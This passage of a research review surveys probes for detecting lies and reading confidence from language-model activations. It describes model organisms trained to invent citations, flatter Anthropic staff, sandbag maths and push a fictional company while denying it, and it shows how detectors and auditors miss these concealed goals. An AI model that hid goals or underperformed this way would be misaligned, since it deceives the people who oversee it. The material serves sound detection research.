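Few existing models trained to lie came with good evidence of a hidden belief, and many started from Llama 3.3 70B, which reports unreliably on itself. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had never learned, the ordinary version of Llama claimed to have them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. A false denial from a model that is so often wrong about its own behaviour may be a mistake rather than a lie.

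Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms from Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B, each with a hidden behaviour that it denies when asked. They tried seven behaviours in both models, but dropped one of the 14 combinations because the model did not lie consistently. One organism invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety. Another uncritically praises anyone who appears to work at Anthropic. A third does badly at mathematics on purpose, but only in English.

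To make an organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt with a description of the behaviour and an instruction to conceal it. They ran the original model with this prompt on about 2,000 generated questions, mixed with ordinary trivia. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the transcripts. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the corrected transcripts, so that it would behave the same way without instructions.

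The researchers kept only transcripts whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also gave some model organisms new tasks where the belief matters but isn't mentioned. The organisms that assume the user's gender acted on that assumption in an average of 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen3.6. An earlier organism that was supposed to think the user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

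On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. This is weaker evidence because the training transcripts contained such reasoning, and the model may have learned to write it without believing it. The gender tasks are more convincing when the assumption affects the answer itself.

Each organism then answered questions about its hidden behaviour and similar control questions that it had no reason to lie about. For example, the researchers asked the gender organisms whether they knew the user's gender and, as a control, whether they knew the user's age or hair colour. The table gives medians, alongside results for the original models when they were prompted to lie.

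| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge's balanced accuracy stayed at 0.82, but every lie in this test was visible in the reasoning. The judge would lose that advantage if a model learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning.

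The two probes had the same AUROC on trained lies, so the Apollo probe's much lower balanced accuracy comes from its misplaced threshold.

### Separating the training from the behaviour

Trained lies differ from prompted trivia lies in that they come from fine-tuning and concern the model's own behaviour or what it knows about the user. Either difference could have caused the drop. To separate them, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen3.5 27B the system prompts they had used to create the gender organisms. These prompted copies tell the same lies without fine-tuning.

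The Apollo probe did no better on the copies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. The unrelated-questions detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.51 and an AUROC of at most 0.70. Both detectors evidently fail on this kind of lie whether or not anyone trained the model to tell it. This fits the failures of other probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the copies and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93. This is one of the better results for any probe in the study, because the same system prompt preceded the lies about gender and the honest answers about age. A probe that only detected the prompt would have scored the lies and the honest answers the same. The Did-You-Lie probe might still have detected that a question touched on the subject the prompt told the model to conceal.

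Cooney and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused this probe's drop in performance on the trained gender organisms. They refitted the probe on each organism, so a change in the model's internal coordinates can't explain the drop. Fine-tuning may have made the denial more like a habit, which would leave less of a lie for the probe to detect.

The effect of training looks smaller when measured by AUROC. The Did-You-Lie probe scored about 0.83 on the trained gender organisms, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues, who read the value off a chart in Cooney and colleagues' paper. That is about 0.1 lower than its score on the prompted copies. The comparison is rough because the 0.83 averages over organisms built on two versions of Qwen, while the copies used only one. It also covers only one behaviour, and nobody made prompted copies of the other five.

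These organisms learned from transcripts of a model following a prompt, so their lies probably resemble prompted lies more than those of a model that picked up deception by itself would. Lies learned in other ways may be harder or easier to detect.

A lie detector can score well overall but poorly on the lies that matter most, those that nobody prompted or deliberately trained. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested detectors on DolusChat with two Llama models. The overall AUROC was 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter one. On deceptive answers from a model with an added instruction to deceive, the detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00. On those from a model with no such instruction, the scores were much closer to chance (0.5), at 0.54 and 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.53 and 0.72 for the larger.

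### Detecting the fine-tuned copy instead of the lie

In a study of five models, probes detected trained falsehoods almost perfectly, which seems at first to contradict all this. For *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. All five models are transformers from the Pythia, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 lines, with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters.

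Linear probes were trained on TruthfulQA to distinguish the "honest" copy's activations from the "dishonest" copy's. AUROC reached 1.000 within the first three layers in four of the models, and 0.9997 in the smallest, Pythia 1.4B. On MMLU exam questions, the same probes still scored at least 0.993 in the four larger models and 0.913 in Pythia.

This evidence doesn't show that these probes detect lies. The "dishonest" copy learned to give wrong answers, and Zolfaghari doesn't claim that it retained the right ones. Each copy also always has the same label, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting which copy is running.

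Zolfaghari tested for this by fine-tuning two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe distinguished these copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, starting from the first layer. Fine-tuning therefore leaves traces strong enough to explain the main result even without a difference in honesty.

Zolfaghari argues that the two signals are largely separate, because the direction that distinguishes the random copies has an average cosine below 0.05 with the direction that distinguishes the honest copy from the dishonest one. But each fine-tuning run may change the model in its own way. A low cosine doesn't rule this out, because the differences between two pairs of copies could point in different directions even if neither difference has anything to do with honesty.

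The same probing method gave an AUROC of only 0.72 to 0.84 on the original models, before any fine-tuning. This is roughly what one might expect from a model that partly distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, and the increase from there to 1.000 could come entirely from the identity of the copy.

Rewording the questions lowered AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. Zolfaghari takes this as a sign that the direction depends on the wording, but that doesn't fit well with the success on MMLU, where the wording is completely different. Another possible cause is that this test used new copies, perhaps made with different settings, because the original computing environment had been lost. If the probe came from the old copies and the reworded questions ran through the new ones, a probe that detects one particular copy would fail this way.

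A better test keeps the weights fixed and compares a model's lies with its own honest answers, as the control questions do for Cooney and colleagues' model organisms. Scores on this test are much lower.

### A recipe with more data and a larger probe

Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on the same seven hidden behaviours. They trained their probes on FIBS, the collection of 163,016 transcripts described earlier, whose labels hold for any model. About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" If the earlier answer was true, "Yes" is honest and "No" is false, and the reverse holds if the earlier answer was false. The label depends on both the earlier answer and the final word, so the probe needs some sign of whether the two match.

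Their "axial" probe is also more elaborate. It is a small transformer that takes activations from six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, and combines them first across tokens and then across layers. They compared it with simpler probes, including a set of linear probes, one per layer, whose scores they averaged.

When the seven behaviours were trained into Qwen3.6 27B, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The comparison isn't exact, because Cooney and colleagues averaged over two base models and the honest examples were different. The axial probe was also run with the model's written reasoning in context, and that reasoning states the hidden goal openly. With the reasoning removed and the question "Did you respond truthfully?" added, the median for the same seven behaviours was 0.90, still a large improvement over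 0.75.

It is unclear how much of the improvement needs the larger probe. In the test with the reasoning left in, linear probes on single layers had medians from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. At the best layer, the new training data and other changes had already closed more than half of the gap. In the test without the reasoning, the averaged linear probes reached 0.90 over eight organisms, and the axial probe reached 0.91.

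The table gives results for the eight organisms without the reasoning. The eighth, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves, recommends a fictional company called Bird Labs to business customers. The "Self-report" baseline uses no probe. It compares the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false positives | Self-report AUROC |
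|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids helping with harm to animals | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' work | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 |
| Does badly at maths in English | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 |
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 0.99 |

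Despite an AUROC around 0.9, the probe caught a median of only 40% of lies at a 2% false positive rate. Self-report did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and 39% of lies caught, and it did far better on the two gender organisms. These models deny their secrets in words, but their output probabilities partly reveal them. Anyone with access to those probabilities could use them without fitting a probe, so results on these lies are weak evidence of how a probe would do against a model that conceals its secret better.

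Hollinsworth and colleagues think the maths organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about it without prior context. In its reasoning, it writes that it is "trained to underperform", whereas the gender organisms write that they know the user's gender. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the organism getting a maths question wrong. The example may have activated the belief, or it may have made the lie easier to detect, because the denial now contradicts something a few lines earlier, as most lies in the training data do.

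The Bird Labs organism was built so that the same denial is a lie in one setting and true in another. A line in its system prompt marks the user as a business customer or a free user, and the model has the hidden goal only with business customers. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to free users. The weights were the same in both cases, so the probe wasn't just detecting a mark left by fine-tuning, as it could have been in Zolfaghari's design. However, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would get an honest denial and a low probe score, and wouldn't learn about the goal.

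Hollinsworth and colleagues also fitted their probes to nine ordinary models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi lines. Nemotron-3 matters architecturally because NVIDIA built it largely from state-space layers and used attention in only some layers. It keeps the residual stream, so researchers can fit a probe in the usual way.

In one test, the researchers found exam questions that a model answered the same way in all ten tries, then told it that the answer key gave a different letter. The model often switched and argued for the new answer without mentioning the key. The researchers then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key and filled in "Yes" as its reply, which was false if the model had switched. On the two larger Nemotron-3 models, Kimi K3 and every Qwen3.5 model with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe flagged 53% to 97% of the false replies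 and at most 7% of the true ones. On the smallest Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models, it flagged at least 20% of the true replies.

Another test used lies that the researchers did not create. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and the probes had to distinguish these from truthful answers. With a follow-up question, all four types of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on Kimi K3 and on the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, but only 0.61 to 0.80 on the 2-billion-parameter model. For some models, the truthful answers came from as few as two questions, so the probes may have separated the answers partly by subject matter.

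In both tests, a probe could also do well by recognising that an answer is factually wrong. The exam answers that a model gives ten times out of ten are usually correct, so switching to the key's letter usually means switching to a wrong answer. The political falsehoods contradict facts that the models probably learned in training. A probe can't use general knowledge to detect the hidden-goal denials, and the same method missed more than half of those lies in most of the organisms.

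## Whether confidence can be read from the inside of any architecture

Researchers can label a model's mistakes with an answer key, or with unit tests if it writes code, but to label its lies they have to establish what it believes. Refitting a confidence probe on a new model is therefore much easier than refitting a lie detector, and researchers have already done it on looped and diffusion models. But low output probabilities, long answers and hard questions also predict mistakes, so a probe is worth fitting only if it adds information to these signals.

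### Output probability, stated confidence and the probe's estimate

Suppose a model gives the two tokens in its answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The answer's output probability is their product, 0.36. Longer answers get smaller products, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which here is $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. Both figures measure how likely the model was to write those exact words. If the model splits its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", each version gets a low figure even though both are right.

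The other two measures are the model's stated confidence, which it generates like any other text, and a probe's estimate, which the model might not use.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues explored two further options. First, they showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of "True" as the confidence. Tran (2026) reports in *Not One Belief* that they found this measure, P(True), fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks. Second, they trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly, a measure called P(IK), for "probability that I know".

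Semantic entropy takes a different route. Researchers sample several answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If ten answers all mean "Canberra", $H$ is 0. If five mean "Canberra" and five "Sydney", it is 0.69. Sampling costs about ten times as much computation as answering once. In 2024 Kossen and colleagues reduced that cost with semantic entropy probes, which estimate $H$ from activations, as Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time still has an entropy of 0, so probes trained directly on right and wrong answers have an advantage there.

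These measures don't all track one underlying confidence. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B short factual questions, sent a follow-up message, and recorded four measures on the same transcripts. When the follow-up only asked the model to answer again, accuracy stayed flat, but stated confidence fell, output probability often rose, and P(True) barely moved. The fourth measure, a probe fitted to the first answers, rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model repeated its mistake, and also rose when the model switched to the right answer. Results on Llama 3 8B gave some support to this pattern, but the pattern didn't hold up on new questions with four other models. Anyone who fits a confidence probe to opening answers should test it again before using it later in a conversation.

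Stated confidence may be unreliable because it reflects a model's commitment to an answer rather than evidence that the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to give the user the answer or abstain. According to Tran, stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness.

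### A probe against a forecaster's own figures

The clearest comparison between a probe and stated confidence comes from models that forecast news events. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, worked mainly with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further in forecasting. Some of the researchers work at Eternis, which built the model, and others at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The model reads retrieved articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability.

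Their probe takes layer 21 activations from late in the reasoning, measures how they vary together from token to token, and turns the result into a probability that the forecast is right. They also fitted simpler probes to GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, two mixture-of-experts models not specially trained for this task.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
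| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On the Eternis model, the probe and the model's stated confidence ranked forecasts equally well, so they differed only in scale. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true only 44% of the time. A developer could correct most of this with a lookup table that turns 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44. Building the table requires labelled forecasts, as does training the probe, but the comparison used labels only for the probe. The gap between 0.044 and 0.093 is therefore weak evidence that activations contain information missing from the stated figures.

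The GLM results look stronger because the probes also ranked forecasts better, but some of the reasoning these probes read already contained the answer or a probability. When Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 on GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 on GLM-4.7-Flash, where the 95% interval included zero.

They also tested the Eternis probe on new sources. On questions from Sky Sports, its ECE was 0.064, against 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera, the figures were 0.140 and 0.178, and stated confidence ranked the forecasts only a little better than chance (0.587). The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence on both sources, but its calibration error on Al Jazeera questions was three times as high as on the original test.

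The probe probably detects, in large part, how easy the question is. A probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The Eternis model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved articles contained the answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe that detected only whether the articles contained a likely answer would therefore do well, and a simple classifier that read the articles might too. Sarfati and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include such a classifier.

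The researchers also call their probe a lie detector, based on a further experiment. They removed one article at a time and checked whether the forecast and the written reasoning changed. In 107 of the 460 cases where the forecast moved noticeably, the reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary variation. The probe's score still moved in those 107 cases, in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. This is useful evidence that written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. But leaving something out is different from asserting something the model believes is false, and a reader can detect the change in the forecast without a probe by comparing the two stated probabilities.

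### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, possibly because the two depend on different parts of its activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted two linear probes to Qwen2.5-7B. One predicted how often the model would get a question right in 50 tries, from a prompt that asked only for the answer. The other predicted the confidence the model would state, from a prompt that asked only for its confidence. The cosine between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer, which is about what two random directions would give in a space of that size. They report the same separation in Llama and Mistral models.

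Orthogonal weights don't mean that the two scores are unrelated. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

$$\text{Cov}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h) = w_1^{\top} \Sigma\, w_2$$

which can be large even when $w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$. Take $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$, and suppose the activations for three questions are $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 3)$. The directions are at right angles, but the two probes give identical scores. This is how a forecaster's stated confidence could rank answers as well as a correctness probe, whatever the angle between the two directions.

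The angle also depends on how one computes the directions. With differences between class means instead of regression weights, Miao and Ungar found that the cosine reached 0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. They interpret the negative value as a sign that reasoning contaminates the confidence signal. The reversal can't be general, since the Eternis model stated its confidence after reasoning, and its forecasts were better when that confidence was higher.

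Miao and Ungar changed the confidence that models state by adding or subtracting the direction for stated confidence. This moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%. The effect on Qwen2.5-7B was sometimes much smaller, such as a move from 53% to 64% on TruthfulQA. They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to push each answer, and report that calibration improved by a factor of four to seven.

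Xi and colleagues fine-tune a model to state a probe's confidence estimate in its reply. They had Qwen3-14B answer questions many times, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and trained the base model on the altered text. On questions unlike those used in training, the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Users don't need access to activations, but the developer still has to fit a probe to each model before fine-tuning it.

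### When the ranking transfers and the calibration doesn't

The calibration of a fixed set of scores depends on both the questions and the model. Suppose a probe assigns a confidence of 0.8 to half of each model's answers and 0.4 to the rest. If model A is right on 80% of the first half and 40% of the second, the scores are calibrated for model A. If model B is right on only 60% and 20%, the same scores are 20 percentage points too high for model B.

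With 100 answers each, model A has 40 right answers at 0.8 and 20 at 0.4, and 10 wrong answers at 0.8 and 30 at 0.4. A random right answer outscores a random wrong one with probability $\frac{40}{60} \times \frac{30}{40} = 0.5$. The two tie with probability $\frac{40}{60} \times \frac{10}{40} + \frac{20}{60} \times \frac{30}{40} \approx 0.417$, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.708. For model B the same sum is

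$$\frac{30}{40}\times\frac{40}{60} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30}{40}\times\frac{20}{60} + \frac{10}{40}\times\frac{40}{60}\right) \approx 0.708$$

The probe ranks both models' answers equally well. Its expected calibration error is 0 on model A but 0.20 on model B, because each confidence there is 0.20 too high.

Subtracting 0.2 from every score would correct the probe for model B without changing the ranking. Finding that number requires grading a sample of model B's answers. About 400 answers would give its overall accuracy to within five percentage points, but it would take more if the error differed between high and low scores. The transfers between model families described earlier were evaluated mostly by AUROC, which measures only ranking, so they don't show that a transferred probe's probabilities are usable without this step.

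Good ranking and good calibration often don't occur together. Xi and colleagues cite Tao and colleagues' comparison of 80 models, in which the two were almost unrelated. When Xi and colleagues applied their own probe, trained on trivia questions, to the mathematics problems of MATH-500, it still ranked answers, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were correct.

Rescaling fixes calibration with little computation when labels are available. Platt scaling, for example, replaces a score $s$ with $\sigma(as + c)$ and fits the two numbers $a$ and $c$ to labelled answers. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the scores doesn't change. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a probe had the lowest ECE of six confidence signals before rescaling, but output-based signals became much more competitive afterwards. The Brier score is the average squared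 gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. After rescaling, the best probe scored 0.184 and the best output-based signal 0.187.

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, ran a similar comparison on three small Llama 3 models that call software tools. Their method decodes the text each layer would produce if it were the last one and compares it with the final output. A classifier then combines these similarities with the output probability. For Llama 3 8B, the raw output probability had a smoothed expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.184. Two methods that only rescale this probability reduced the error to 0.041 and 0.039. The new method scored 0.037 or 0.040, depending on the classifier, so the internal features improved calibration little or not at all beyond rescaling.

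They did help decide which tool calls to make. If a correct call scores 1, no call scores 0 and a wrong call scores −9, a call made with confidence $p$ has an expected score of $p - 9(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.9. Under this scoring, the rescaled output probabilities averaged 0.000, no better than never calling a tool, while the best version of the new method averaged 0.024. When a wrong call scored −1 instead, it averaged 0.100, against 0.033 for the better of the two rescaled versions.

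Sarfati and colleagues found a comparable split in mathematics. They trained probes on one set of problems, tested them on harder competition problems, and rescaled the alternative confidence scores. For the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe beat the best alternative on both AUROC (0.894 against 0.752) and ECE (0.083 against 0.270). After they trained the same model further with rewards for calibrated stated confidence, the probe still ranked answers better (AUROC 0.929 against 0.865), but the rescaled stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143). How much a probe adds to calibration therefore depends on the model's training as well as its architecture.

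A probe transfers best to new questions within the same kind of task. Xi and colleagues trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's answers to TriviaQA, using activations at the last token before the answer, and tested it on three other sets of factual questions.

| Questions | Accuracy | Stated ECE | Probe ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
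| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Accuracy fell from 73% to 27% between the first two sets, and the probe's average confidence must have fallen with it, since its ECE barely changed. A correction fitted to stated confidence on TriviaQA would not have worked on the other sets, where overconfidence was much greater. A probe refitted on Ministral 3 8B also had a far lower ECE than that model's stated confidence. The mathematics result suggests that this robustness does not extend to a different kind of task.

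In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason. They computed directions from wrong to right answers for science questions, school subjects and TruthfulQA. The directions were nearly orthogonal in small Qwen and Llama models and partly overlapped in a small Gemma model. A direction from the science questions worked on related school subjects but not on TruthfulQA. The method scored 0.693 at detecting wrong answers, against 0.578 for output probability. Because the benchmarks supplied the candidate answers, this is closer to testing whether a text is true than whether a model can predict its own mistakes.

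### Length and difficulty as rival explanations

Response length sometimes explains little of a probe's performance. In the reader-model study of RAGTruth described earlier, length alone predicted unsupported content with an AUROC of 0.664. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, their probe's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

A richer description of the text is harder for a probe to beat. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. On hard mathematics problems, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen3 4B and 0.77 for the 8B model, while the probe reached 0.81 for both. The probe's lead was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers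 had decided beforehand to require as evidence that it used information in the activations. Adding the probe's score to the text features did improve predictions, so it wasn't entirely redundant.

Wrong solutions were a minority, so the same probe could be well calibrated overall despite large errors on them. On the 8B model, it gave at least a 50% chance of success to 81% of the wrong solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable, and to 47% of those that remained recoverable throughout.

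Question difficulty is a more serious rival explanation. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. A probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning, while a baseline that used length and the spread of the next-token probabilities reached at most 0.59 after eight. But the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, and those rates imply that a detector given only the label "easy" or "hard" would score about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones, so it detected something beyond the label, though difficulty still varies within each group. David also cut off every solution at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit, so the probe may partly have predicted which solutions would finish in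 time.

Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty. On that test, the probe that Xi and colleagues had found very well calibrated scored only 0.650 on Qwen and 0.637 on Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer came up. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. The probe is good at estimating whether the model can handle a question, which may be all a user needs to decide whether to check the answer, but it is poor at identifying which of the model's answers is right.

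### Diffusion models

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses this stricter comparison on six diffusion models that write code, comparing only attempts at the same problem. A program counts as right if it passes its tests. The probe is the difference between the average activations of passing and failing attempts, and its highest AUROC for each model ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82.

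One test of whether the probe was just recognising tidy code used programs with tiny changes, such as "<" replaced with "<=", and compared versions that passed with versions that failed. On one of the models, DiffuCoder-7B, the probe still scored 0.67 on one benchmark and 0.69 on another. So correctness can be read from inside a model that revises many positions at once, even when the correct and incorrect code look almost the same.

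The probe adds almost nothing to the output probabilities, however. In a separate test on DiffuCoder, it scored 0.842, while a score based on token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at each position, reached 0.838. The test covered only 95 attempts at 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues reported the probe's score from the layer that did best on those same attempts, which favours the probe. On Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary transformer, the probe scored 0.677, lower than output probability at 0.703.

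In these tests with output-based scores, the researchers subtracted the average activation over all attempts at a problem before scoring them, which someone with a single program couldn't do. The results also concern ranking, so they don't show whether a probe could give a calibrated probability that one diffusion-written program is correct.

In this study, a probe on GLM-4.5-Air did little better than one trained on shuffled labels, whereas a probe on the same model had scored 0.783 on forecasts. The studies used different tasks and types of probe. They also made different comparisons, with the forecasting study looking at answers to different questions and this one at attempts at the same problem. One would expect such a drop if the forecasting probe mainly detected easy questions.

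### Looped models

A looped model runs the same layers several times, so researchers can fit a probe to any layer on any pass. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studies Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times. The model is tested on small logic puzzles, each with a few facts and rules, and has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

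The first version of the test had a flaw that could affect other studies. Kirin cut each reply just before the line marked "final answer" and tested whether activations up to that point predicted success. An audit found that 56% of the replies had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been evaluating a finished answer. The new test uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from replies that haven't given an answer by that point. On this test, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

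Difficulty may account for some of that lead, but we can't tell how much from Kirin's comparison. On 1,164 further questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about each question predicted success about as well as the activations did. Adding the activations to these predictors raised AUROC by about 0.05, but the interval for that gain included zero.

The probe still scored a right answer higher than a wrong answer to the same question 74% of the time, which question difficulty can't explain. This is based on only 73 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 64% to 84%, and the same test was inconclusive on school mathematics and on a second version of the model. A language model that Kirin fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the information is in the text. When several complete answers to a question were available, the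 early probe added nothing measurable to what their agreement already showed.

In a separate task, a probe at layer 8 picked the best of several finished answers 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% for guessing. On the first pass, a probe trained on the last pass worked almost as well as one trained on the first. The direction the probe reads seems to stay roughly the same across passes while the signal along it gets stronger, so "layer 8" is less ambiguous in this model than its design suggests. Probes also worked on closely related Ouro models without refitting, much as they do between a transformer and its fine-tuned copy.

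### State-space, hybrid and mixture-of-experts models

The evidence for state-space models is older and more limited. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B, a state-space model, and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They trained both models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether the probes could identify the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob".

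Averaged over 11 tasks, the class-means probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, while logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69. Because the two models learned from the same text, this is a much cleaner test of architecture than comparing Llama with Qwen, and it gives no sign that a state-space design makes truth harder to read. However, the comparison covers only one pair of small models, and the Mamba probe did no better than guessing on two of the arithmetic tasks. It also tests whether probes can recover the truth from models trained to make errors, not whether they can read calibrated confidence. There seems to be no published test of calibrated confidence on a pure state-space model.

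Hybrids combine state-space layers with a few attention layers, which make up about 8% of the layers in *Nemotron-H* (2025). Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie probes worked on the larger models of the later Nemotron-3 line, which suggests that confidence probes would work on them too. However, no known study has fitted a confidence probe to a hybrid and checked the probe's calibration.

Mixture-of-experts models are better covered. They include the two GLM models, two of the six diffusion models, and one of the models on which Deng and colleagues tested CHORD. Probes can find a signal in these models, but none of these comparisons pairs a mixture-of-experts model with a standard one trained on the same text, so they don't show whether the design strengthens or weakens the signal.
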